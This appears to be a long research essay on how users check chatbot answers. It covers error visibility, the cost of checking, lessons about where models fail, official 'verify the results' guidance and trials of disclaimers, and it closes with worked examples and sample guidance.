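*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do to make AI usable. Of those who complained about wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they check the output against other sources, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents also said they check because they have seen AI make obvious errors. If seeing errors keeps people checking, they will probably check less as visible errors become rarer.

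Interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, support this. One participant checked the system's work at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several participants did not realise they had stopped paying attention until a result violated their expectations. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites older research showing that people miss a larger share of signals when those signals are rare, as in the baggage-screening experiment, and also do worse the longer they watch. The paper's own experiment was on language models, so it adds no new evidence about people.

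Checking less when errors are rarer is partly sensible, because each check is less likely to find one. But users can't see the true error rate, only the errors they notice. Suppose an old chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its user notices 80% of the errors, while a new one is wrong 5% of the time and the user notices 20%. The user notices 8 errors per 100 answers from the old chatbot and 1 from the new one, so the error rate seems to have fallen to an eighth of what it was when it has only halved.

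About 60% of the new chatbot's users would notice no error in their first 50 answers, although those answers would contain 2.5 errors on average. From that experience, they would conclude that checking is a waste of effort. Errors that are hard to see therefore also make a chatbot seem more accurate than it is, and users need to learn the error rate from somebody who has checked more thoroughly.

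Some evidence suggests the opposite. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, people who were very familiar with generative AI had about 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people unfamiliar with it. None of these studies varied a chatbot's error rate and counted how often people checked, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### The same answer at different costs

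The same answer can be cheap for one person to check and expensive for another. Suppose three farmers ask a chatbot how much fertiliser to use, and the answer is wrong 5% of the time. A missed error costs 300 minutes of work and a repair costs 20. By the formula in the first section, a check is worth making if it takes less than 5% × d × 280 minutes. The numbers are again invented:

| Farmer's situation | Time a check takes | Detection probability | Time a check saves on average | Missed errors per 1,000 answers |
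|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good connection, free local advice online | 3 minutes | 90% | 12.6 minutes | 5 (checks) |
| Connection that keeps dropping | 15 minutes | 90% | 12.6 minutes | 50 (doesn't check) |
| Only advice written for another climate | 3 minutes | 20% | 2.8 minutes | 50 (doesn't check) |

All three farmers act sensibly, but two of them miss ten times as many errors as the first. A lack of skill has the same effect as a lack of local sources, because somebody who can't understand a source is unlikely to find an error by checking it. The notice "Verify the results" is good advice only for the first farmer.

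Oyemike and colleagues compared how often people with and without connection problems check chatbot answers. About 43% of the respondents they could classify complained of slow answers or said that AI tools need a stronger internet signal. Of these, 80.7% said they check answers against other sources, compared with 87.2% of the others. The researchers suggest that people with poor connections check less because checking uses the same scarce connection. Respondents described reloading stalled pages and giving up when the mobile data cost more than the answer was worth. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that poor connections reduce checking.

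The survey may understate the problem. It ran online, 95% of the respondents were under 35, and 85% had education beyond secondary school, so people with the worst connections or the least schooling were mostly absent. It also relied on self-reports, and it counted how many sources people used but didn't measure the time or money they spent. Kelley and colleagues mention another group for whom checking is more burdensome. Perera and colleagues found that blind people who use AI in spreadsheets have more complex ways of checking than sighted users do.

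## Lessons on where a chatbot errs most often

Users who miss most of a chatbot's errors can't learn from experience where it fails, but someone with a large set of checked answers could find out and teach them. If a few kinds of request account for many of the errors, users could avoid the chatbot for those and trust it with the rest. Because users would only have to recognise the kind of request, these lessons could protect them even from errors that nobody would notice in the answer.

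### Traffic lights and exam questions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that produces such lessons. The program starts with examples of a task, the answers people gave alone, and records of when people working with an AI relied on it. It then looks for groups of similar examples where people would do better if they relied on the AI either more or less than they do. A language model describes each group, and the program improves the description by finding examples that don't fit it.

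In each lesson, people try one example from a group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, and whether to use or ignore the AI for it. They repeat the lessons they get wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. During the test, some people got on-screen advice about whether to use the AI's answer, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them.

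| Share of answers right | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons and with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with the AI and on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, but it isn't clear what people learned. One of the ten descriptions was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Practice with feedback may have helped more than the descriptions. People who had practice and feedback on examples from another method, without descriptions, reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point gap between them and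 the people who had the lessons could easily be chance.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this was partly because the AI was so much better than the people, and partly because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt the AI. Everyone had also read a card with general information about the AI, including its average accuracy, so the experiment measured only how much the lessons helped people who already had that information.

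### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the lessons had failed with a language model. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern to teach. To test this, they defined two measures for any group of questions with something in common:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

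error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 100 wrong. Of the 120 questions that involve adding fractions, it gets 40 wrong. This group's coverage, its share of all the errors, is 40/100 = 40%. Its error ratio, wrong answers to right ones, is 40/80 = 0.5, so one answer in three is wrong. Word problems, including many of those on fractions, make up 600 of the questions, and the chatbot gets 80 of them wrong. Their coverage is 80%, but their error ratio is only 80/520, or about 0.15. Someone who stopped using the chatbot for word problems would avoid 80 wrong answers but lose 520 right ones.

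Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, though they say a lower threshold may suit medicine. They took questions from MMLU, the exam collection that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and grouped them by subject. They also grouped the 4,900 school mathematics problems in MathCAMPS by the skill each one requires.

| Model | Questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors covered |
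|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU, mathematics | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU, health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

There were patterns to teach, but fewer for the newer GPT-4o, which had only one. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of the other 88.8% of the model's errors.

A pattern can also pass the threshold and still lead to bad advice. Stringham and colleagues give the example of a lesson that tells people not to use the AI for linear equations. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right 67% of the time, while people in the exam experiment were right 52.8% of the time on their own. People at that skill level would get more questions wrong by following such advice, and would benefit only on questions with an error ratio above about 0.9. Stringham and colleagues call it an open problem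 how to help users who know they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task themselves.

Finding patterns in wrong answers automatically is another weak point. Stringham and colleagues tried four methods, and the most accurate was generally to give a language model the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. The method from the earlier study often missed important details.

### Predicting when the AI will fail

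Stringham and colleagues also think that the accuracy of people using an AI is the wrong test of a lesson, since someone may rightly avoid the AI and still get the question wrong. They tested whether people could predict when the AI was likely to fail. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, looked at 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, wouldn't use it or were uncertain. The participants then studied the patterns from the earlier experiment and went through the same questions again.

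Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The study didn't measure whether they would have answered more questions correctly, so it doesn't contradict the finding that lessons didn't improve accuracy with a language model.

The lessons helped in some subjects and did harm in others:

| Subject | Predictions right before | Predictions right after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
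| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

No lesson covered moral scenarios, but participants learned in one that the AI does well on sociology, and they seem to have thought this applied to moral scenarios too. Before the lessons, they predicted that the AI would fail on 16 moral questions, and afterwards on only 3. A lesson about where an AI is reliable can therefore increase overreliance on questions that only look similar.

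Much of the improvement may have come from recognising when no lesson applied, rather than from predicting failures. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that matched none of the patterns, to see whether people would notice. The share who did rose from 0% to 63%, which is unsurprising because at first they had no patterns to compare the questions with. If those five were among the 20, as the total number of answers implies, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 for the others. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without lessons.

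### Two patterns with the same error ratio

Coverage and error ratio don't measure whether users would notice the errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong. Sixty of the requests are for rhyming poems and 60 for dates in local history, and it gets 20 of each wrong. The two groups have the same coverage and error ratio, but a user who just reads the answers might notice 19 of the 20 poems that don't rhyme and only 1 of the 20 wrong dates.

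Now suppose that a lesson persuades the user to look up every rhyme or date, which takes 2 minutes per answer and exposes every error:

| | Rhyming poems | Local dates |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 20% |
| Error ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors noticed without the lesson | 19 | 1 |
| Further errors caught after the lesson | 1 | 19 |
| Minutes of checking for each further error caught | 120 | 6.3 |

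The lesson on poems could still save time if it led people to write their own poems instead of asking a chatbot, which fails a third of the time. But it would protect hardly anyone from believing a mistake.

A more useful measure would be a pattern's share of the errors that users miss. If users miss half of the other 60 errors, they miss 50 altogether. The poems account for 2% of those and the dates for 38%. But this measure would require testing what users notice, which is more work than marking the chatbot's answers.

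Mozannar and colleagues' program comes closer to this than the two measures do, because it uses records of when people relied on the AI. If people already reject the AI's wrong answers to some kind of question, a lesson about that kind of question wouldn't help them, and nothing would lead the program to produce one. Stringham and colleagues tested the program without such records because they wanted only patterns in the AI's errors.

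### Matching the effort to the failure rate

By the formula in the first section, when two checks are equally quick and reliable, the one on the more error-prone output is more worthwhile. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that teaches students to check more where errors are more likely. Students check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, because studies cited by Gogovi found that 30% to 50% of such details were invented. For tools such as Elicit, which take information directly from research papers, they check a 25% sample.

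Suppose a student has 40 references from a chatbot that gets 30% wrong and 40 facts from a tool that gets 2% wrong. Checking a quarter of the references would leave about 9 of the 12 expected errors, so the student should check them all. Checking all 40 facts would find less than one error on average. Both are easy to look up, so the student would need to know the error rates to see that the references need more checking.

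The advice depends on accurate error rates, and the sample can't replace them. If 5 of the 40 facts were wrong, a random sample of 10 would miss all the errors about 22% of the time. Error rates for chatbots answering from memory may also be too high for those that now search the web. Besides using rates, Gogovi warns that invented material often fits the field so well that only an expert would notice it. Students reported much more confidence in detecting hallucinations after the course, but that doesn't show they detected more.

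People also have to act on the error rates they know. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. All participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

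More errors made people only slightly less willing to use the tool, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents compared with 6 cents for the bids. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected some failures of their own.

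Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, since these are more surprising. But the average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams lowered bids more than five on hard ones, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The bids are averages over easy and hard diagrams, so they don't show whether people avoided the kind on which they had seen the tool fail, which is what a lesson on failure patterns would need them to do.

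Every failure in this experiment was obvious, and participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future work make the pattern of errors harder to spot, and they expect this to reduce reliance more than surprising errors do. That may be true when people see errors they can't explain, but people who don't notice the errors would probably bid more, because the tool would seem to work.

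### How long a lesson lasts

Lessons about failure patterns go out of date when the model changes. Of the five MathCAMPS patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5, at least four were not worth teaching for GPT-4o. A user who followed the old lessons would avoid the chatbot for problems it now gets right more than two-thirds of the time. Both models are old by late 2026 standards. Gogovi makes the course independent of any one tool because AI changes too quickly for training on a single product to stay useful.

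*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that developers tell users about changes to a model so that they know when to adjust their expectations. This would help, but someone would still have to test the new model to find out which lessons still apply.

Advice about external checks should last longer than advice about which errors people will notice by reading. A lawyer can look up a court case in the same way whichever chatbot cited it. In the tests of mathematical answers, though, the more accurate models often made errors that were harder to see.

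### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Lessons about failure patterns also depend on errors clustering. If a chatbot got 10% of every kind of question wrong, every group would have an error ratio of 0.11, and the only thing to teach would be the overall error rate. The single pattern found for GPT-4o suggests that newer models' errors may be more evenly spread. But Stringham and colleagues looked only for patterns that matched the labels already in their data, so they may have missed others.

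A different kind of randomness appears when someone asks a model the same question repeatedly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic, measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and close to 1 if the model is usually right but occasionally wrong.

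In one version of the measure, a yes-or-no question that the model gets wrong with probability q has a total error of 2q, made up of a consistent part, 2q², and a varying part, 2q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the varying part divided by the total. Suppose two models each answer 100 such questions and get 10% wrong on average. One always fails on the same 10 questions, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 10% chance of failing on each question, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

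Users of these two models need different guidance. For one model, a lesson could warn people about the 10 questions if they have something in common, but asking again would only produce the same wrong answer. The other model has no group of questions to warn about, but asking again works well. If its attempts are independent, three separate chats would all give the same wrong answer only once in a thousand questions.

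Hägele and colleagues tested models available in mid-2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When models reasoned longer or took more steps, a larger share of their error varied between attempts. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

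Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error, so it doesn't show how many errors the model makes. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A user would be better off with a model that had an error-incoherence of 0.9 but was wrong only once in a thousand answers than with that broken model.

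In these tests, the models generally made more errors, and their errors varied more between attempts, on questions that needed longer reasoning. Users could therefore learn to catch errors by asking more than once when a problem has many steps.

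## Guidance that asks whether the user can check

Unlike lessons about a model's failure patterns, advice to rely only on answers you can check needn't change with each new model. In 2023 the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov turned this advice into a flow chart called "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?", which Capilano University in Canada reprints in a library guide. It has three questions:

1. Does it matter if the output is true? If not, ChatGPT is safe to use.
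2. Do you have the expertise to verify that the output is accurate? If not, ChatGPT is unsafe to use.
3. Are you able and willing to take full responsibility, legal and moral, for inaccuracies you miss? If not, ChatGPT is again unsafe to use.

Anyone who gets past all three may use ChatGPT but should "verify each output word and sentence for accuracy and common sense".

Tiulkanov's first question is about the loss from an error (L in the first section's formula), his second is about the detection probability (d), and his third is about who bears the loss. None is about the cost of a check (c) or the error rate (e).

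### Three requests

Suppose someone who can't program has 2,000 photos and asks for a script that renames each one by the date and time it was taken. It matters whether the script works, and they have no expertise, so they end up at "unsafe" on the chart. But they can test the script on a copy of the folder and count the files. If two photos were taken in the same minute, a badly written script may give them the same name, so that one replaces the other and the copy ends up with fewer than 2,000 files. Comparing ten photos with their new names would also expose a script that always reads the wrong date. But if the script gets one photo in twenty wrong, a sample of ten would miss the fault about 60% of the time.

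Suppose a lawyer asks for a court case that supports an argument. Lawyers can answer yes to all three questions, and Steven Schwartz probably would have before *Mata v. Avianca*. Verifying every word would have prevented his mistake, but he checked the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and the chart doesn't explain what counts as verifying. A tenant without a lawyer has to stop at the second question. Like anyone, the tenant can look up whether a case exists, but may be unable to judge whether it supports the argument.

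The chart works best for a medical question, such as whether someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure can also take ibuprofen. A wrong answer could harm them, and they can't tell by reading it that it's wrong. But they still have to decide what to do, and may search the web, ask a friend or just take the ibuprofen. How safe a chatbot is for them depends partly on how it compares with those alternatives.

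*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a trial by Bean and colleagues that compared chatbots with people's usual resources. The 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without a chatbot. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases.

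These models are old, but the gap shows why a published error rate can mislead. A user who knew that the chatbot was right 94.9% of the time would have expected to do far better than people did. The review attributes the gap partly to the models' mistakes and partly to how people and models interacted.

### Weaknesses of the chart

The script and the citation show that Tiulkanov's second question is too narrow. Someone without expertise can often use an external check, so it would be better to ask whether the user has any way to find out if the answer is wrong.

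Following his instruction to verify every word can also take longer than doing the work. If a report contains 40 statements and each takes 2 minutes to check, the whole report takes 80 minutes. If only 5 could do damage, checking those takes 10 minutes. Verifying every word wouldn't reveal an omission either, such as the missing renewal clause in the summary of a rental contract.

People may also be wrong about their own expertise. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some got error-free suggestions, while others got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although they had better reason than most people to answer yes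 to the second question. Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

The chart leaves out the error rate, so it is too strict about some requests. The first section's invented example of a translation into a language the user can't read would end at "unsafe", although only one translation in a thousand was wrong and the average loss from errors was 0.5 per use. If a human translator cost 20 in the same units, a user who followed the chart and hired one would lose 40 times as much, on average, as one who accepted the errors.

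The chart's three questions are easy to remember, and Tiulkanov wrote them when ChatGPT was new and much less accurate than it is now. The third asks whether the user accepts responsibility for errors, which most advice leaves out. If the user in the first section's spreadsheet example had accepted responsibility for the client's loss, they would have had a reason to check.

### What developers tell users

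OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell users to check answers, but they mostly don't ask whether users are able to. OpenAI's advice is on a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, and a training page, *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026). Anthropic's is on the help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, and Google's is on the help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*. The official advice closest to Tiulkanov's is for judges in England and Wales, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025).

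| Advice | Date | Main wording | What decides whether to check or rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiulkanov's chart | 2023 | "Do you have expertise to verify that the output is accurate?" | The user's expertise |
| OpenAI, help page | Undated | "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source" | The type of content, such as quotes, data and references |
| OpenAI, training page | 10 April 2026 | "Always double-check critical facts with trusted sources" | Importance, and whether the subject is legal, medical or financial |
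| Anthropic, help page | Undated | "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice" | Importance |
| Google, help page | Undated | "Don’t rely on responses from Gemini Apps as medical, legal, financial" or other professional advice | Subject |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | 8 October 2025 | "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify" | Whether the judge can verify the answer |

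OpenAI tells users always to verify certain types of content, including quotes and references. Chatbots sometimes invent these, and users can usually look them up, so advice about accuracy and advice about verifiability agree here. But the list also includes "technical information", which could cover a large share of what people ask ChatGPT, and much of it is hard for a beginner to verify.

OpenAI tells people who can't check for themselves to see a qualified expert before acting on legal, medical or financial advice. In a guide for families, it also explains that a web search can point teenagers to "sources you can verify yourself". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate on its help page, so users have to guess how much checking is worthwhile.

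Anthropic's video tutorial *Can you trust what AI tells you?* compares trust to a dial. People wouldn't question a doctor who recommended eating more carrots, but they would probably want a second opinion before surgery. Checking matters more when an error would do more harm, but it helps only if it can reveal the error. A second surgeon can examine the patient independently, while a patient who rereads a chatbot's answer more carefully may still not find out whether it is wrong.

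How easily users can follow Google's advice to double-check Gemini's answers depends on whether Gemini lists sources. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the notice that appears below every conversation: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, only some answers come with a button that lists sources. Checking those answers may take a few clicks, while checking the others can mean searching from scratch. An older version of that page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, also described a feature for double-checking answers, but the current version doesn't mention it.

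Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's model was still wrong about 10% of the time. It quoted OpenAI executive Nick Turley as saying the company would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". That standard depends only on accuracy. By the formula in the first section, a quick check can be worthwhile even when a chatbot is better than any expert, if an error would be serious, and a check can be a waste of time even when the chatbot is worse than an expert, if little depends on the answer.

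Turley also expected people to use ChatGPT for a second opinion, not as their main source of facts. They would already have an answer to compare with ChatGPT's, but this protects them only if they can tell which is right when the two conflict.

### Guidance for judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that AI tools can help them find material they don't have to hand but "would recognise as correct". It warns them against using the tools to find new information that they can't verify. Judges must still check the final material against authoritative legal sources, even if they recognise it.

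Asking whether users can check an answer is more useful than asking about their expertise in general, because a judge who is an expert in family law may know little about shipping law. It also suits tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. A judge who half remembers a case may need an hour to find it but only two minutes to confirm that a chatbot has named the right one.

The guidance is less clear about unfamiliar cases. Read literally, it allows a judge to ask a chatbot for them, because a judge with access to a legal database can check that a case exists and read it. But it also lists legal research among the tasks it doesn't recommend, so a cautious judge might avoid this use altogether.

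The guidance also warns that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and that chatbots often base their view of the law heavily on American and historic sources. The second warning gives a judge in London a specific kind of error to look for. The guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a useful task, but reminds judges to make sure that the summary is accurate. It also requires them to read the underlying documents, which could reveal an omission.

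The guidance says that people without lawyers rarely have the skills to verify legal information independently, and that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some of them have. A judge who suspects that someone used a chatbot may ask what checks they made, and should tell them that they are responsible for what they submit. The guidance recognises that verifiability depends on the user, but it gives a tenant, for example, no way to check a chatbot's answers before the hearing.

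### Trials of disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

In their survey, Kelley and colleagues found that people preferred being advised to verify results over being warned about mistakes, but a survey can't show whether the advice works. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) studied this question experimentally in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruiting 400 people and analysing the answers of 397. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

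One group got plain advice. A second group got advice that ended with a reminder to verify the information, and a third got advice with the words the model was least certain about highlighted. The fourth group got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the LSAT questions, the results were:

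| Advice | Followed right advice | Didn't follow wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. The plain-advice group came close to 1, and followed wrong advice 56% of the time even though they had already given their own answer. This is a reason to doubt that a second opinion from a chatbot is safe.

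The evidence that the reminder raised the ratio is weak. Bo and colleagues compared ratios 12 times, including three ways of measuring reliance in the jar task, and found only one statistically significant improvement, from the reminder (p = 0.04). With 12 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results on average. Nothing, including the reminder, significantly improved the ratio in the jar task.

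Highlighting and withheld answers made people more cautious about all advice, including advice that was right. Whether that is a good trade depends on the error rate. If R is how often people follow right advice, S is how often they don't follow wrong advice, and e is the share of the advice that is wrong, the share of good decisions is

(1 − e)R + eS.

Highlighting produces more good decisions than plain advice only if more than about 44% of the advice is wrong. The threshold for withheld answers is about 30%. Both therefore look useful in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but not with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, where highlighting would cut the share of good decisions from about 65% to 53%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot's advice the same way. Like Bo and colleagues, it counts rejecting wrong advice as a good decision even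 when the person's own answer was also wrong.

Withholding answers also nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice in the jar task. On the LSAT questions, people across all the groups gained more confidence after a bad decision than after a good one.

Bo and colleagues did not fully test the reminder to verify, because they asked participants not to use outside sources. Participants could only think again about the answer. The result might underestimate the reminder's effect when a good source is easy to reach. It might also overestimate the effect in everyday use, because participants read the reminder only a few times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer.

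*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found no effect from a warning with wording close to ChatGPT's own: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The trial gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, the students saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

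These students hardly followed the advice, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it much. The result is also imprecise, since the 95% interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. Because the researchers had made every case ambiguous, the trial also couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis.

Making people distrust AI in general may not help them resist particular errors. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

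None of the 18 studies in the review's table compared advice about checking with advice about error rates. The review suggests that links to sources make people more likely to attempt a check, while descriptions of where a model fails make them more likely to find the error. But these findings come from separate experiments, and the review does not settle whether one kind of help leads to more successful checks than the other.

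### Sample guidance for the three requests

Guidance for the photo script, the legal citation and the ibuprofen question could start with what would show the answer is wrong. The times in this table are rough estimates, and nobody has tested the guidance on users.

| | Photo script | Legal citation | Ibuprofen question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would show that the answer is wrong? | Files are missing afterwards, or a photo's new name doesn't match its date | The case isn't in a legal database, the quoted words aren't in the case, or the case is about something else | The chatbot says yes, but the leaflet in either packet warns against the combination |
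| What does the check cost? | 10 minutes, on a copy of the folder | 2 minutes to find the case, a few more to find the quotation, and 30 or more to read it | 5 minutes to read the leaflets, or a call to a pharmacist |
| What if you can't check? | Don't run the script on your only copy | Leave the case out, or ask a legal advice service about it | Don't take the two together until a pharmacist or doctor has answered |
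| How can you ask for an answer you can check? | "Put the renamed photos in a new folder and leave the originals alone." | "Give me the court, the year and the full citation, and copy out the passage you rely on." | "What would you need to know about me to answer this, and which part of the leaflet covers it?" |

Keeping the original photos reduces the damage from any error that the check misses. If a wrong date turns up a month later, the user can rename the photo instead of losing it. Many other tasks allow a similar precaution, such as saving the old version of a document or trying a formula on a copy of the spreadsheet. These precautions help even when the user can't judge the answer, but they don't work for a court filing, because the user can't take the filing back once the judge has read it.

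The user should count the files in the folder rather than rely on the total that the script reports. A faulty script can report that it renamed 2,000 photos even if some of them overwrote others. Relying on its total is the same mistake as asking ChatGPT whether the cases it cited exist. A script may also be hostile or depend on an invented package, and running it on a copy of the folder doesn't protect the rest of the computer. If the script has to install anything, the user should first ask somebody who knows the package, or ask the chatbot for a version that needs no installation.

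Asking a chatbot for the exact passage from a court case makes a false quotation easier to find, because the user can search the judgment for it in seconds. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, similarly recommends basing answers on direct quotes, backing claims with citations and allowing the model to say "I don't know". But ChatGPT also invented the passages that Schwartz's firm filed, so a quotation has no value as evidence until the user finds it in an independent source. Even then, the user knows only that the court wrote those words, perhaps while describing an argument that it went on to reject.

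The tenant should look up every citation. Whether to read every case depends on how often the chatbot misrepresents cases, so the guidance could include that rate as well. A tenant who relies on a single case should read it whatever the rate, because the whole argument depends on it.

Even if the leaflet has no warning against it, "yes, you can take both" may still be wrong, for example because the person has a kidney problem that they didn't think to mention. Asking the chatbot what it would need to know might bring such a problem out, though that is a guess based on the gap that Bean and colleagues found between the models alone and people using them.

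Some medical questions, such as whether to see a doctor about stomach pain, can't be checked against a leaflet. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases when tested alone. A reasonable rule is to act on a chatbot's advice to get help, but not to stay at home because it says the symptoms are not serious. This sends some people to a doctor unnecessarily, but that usually does less harm than missing a serious illness. Anyone with severe or sudden symptoms should call for help before asking a chatbot.

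When a user can't read the language of a translation, the guidance has to rely on other people's checks of the chatbot's translations. If those checks show a low error rate and a mistake would do little harm, the user can accept the translation unchecked. If the text is a contract, they should pay a translator.

### Who should do the checking

Advice to check answers can make users do work that developers should do. The company that warns users about errors also earns money from the product, and its advertising may encourage them to trust the product. The review of AI advisors gives the example of DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. In January 2025, a final order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required the company to pay $193,000.

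Leaving the checks to users is also inefficient when many people need the same fact. If a million people each took 2 minutes to check it, they would spend about 33,000 hours on work that a developer or publisher could do once. Farmers with poor connections or no local advice couldn't check it at all.

Courts and tribunals haven't always accepted that a customer should have checked. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Judges have, however, expected lawyers to check citations, because that is part of their job.

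The objection is a good reason not to accept "verify the results" as a substitute for a better product. Developers can reduce errors, make sure links support the claims next to them and have chatbots say when they found no source. Guidance about checks can also show what users lack. If the only honest advice to a tenant is to leave the case out, the tenant needs a free legal database, a legal advice service or a more reliable chatbot.

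But developers can't take over every check. Only the owner of the photos knows whether the new names are what they wanted, and only the patient knows about a symptom they haven't described. Users also have to decide what to do with today's chatbots, whoever is to blame for the errors. The advice is unfair mainly when it tells people to make checks they can't make, and asking whether they can check is a way to avoid that.

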